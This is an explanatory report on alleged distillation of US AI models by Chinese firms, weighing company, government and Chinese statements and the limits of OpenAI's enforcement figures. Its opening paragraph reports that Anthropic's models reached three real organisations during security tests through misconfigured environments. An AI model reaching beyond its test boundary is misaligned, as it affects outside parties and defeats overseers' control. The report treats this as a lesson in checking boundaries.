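In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached three real organisations during security tests because the test environments were misconfigured. Operators therefore have to check that a boundary holds before they rely on it, in tests as well as in deployment. Quantum cloud providers would have to do the same before letting customers share a chip.

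### How far to trust the record

Almost everything known about these campaigns comes from the companies whose models were copied or from the US government. The companies can see account data that outsiders cannot, but they compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic also argues in its February statement that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

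Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and that Google documented similar attempts to copy Gemini. The US agencies' advisory named six companies, five of which Anthropic had also named by September.

The advisory contains at least one error or imprecise date, though. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out.

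In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. This defends distillation in general but does not address the alleged false identities and stolen cards, or explain how Anthropic's figures could be wrong.

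The companies have mostly stayed silent. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in WSVN's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic included among the seven companies three months later.

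Outsiders also cannot tell how much copying the providers prevented. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer. More copying would raise that number, but so would better detection or a stricter rule that also catches honest customers. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know how many copying accounts OpenAI missed and how many of the accounts it acted against were innocent. Similarly, the lack of observed attempts on Mythos could mean that restricted access deterred attackers, that they had enough to gain from the public models, or that Anthropic missed their attempts.
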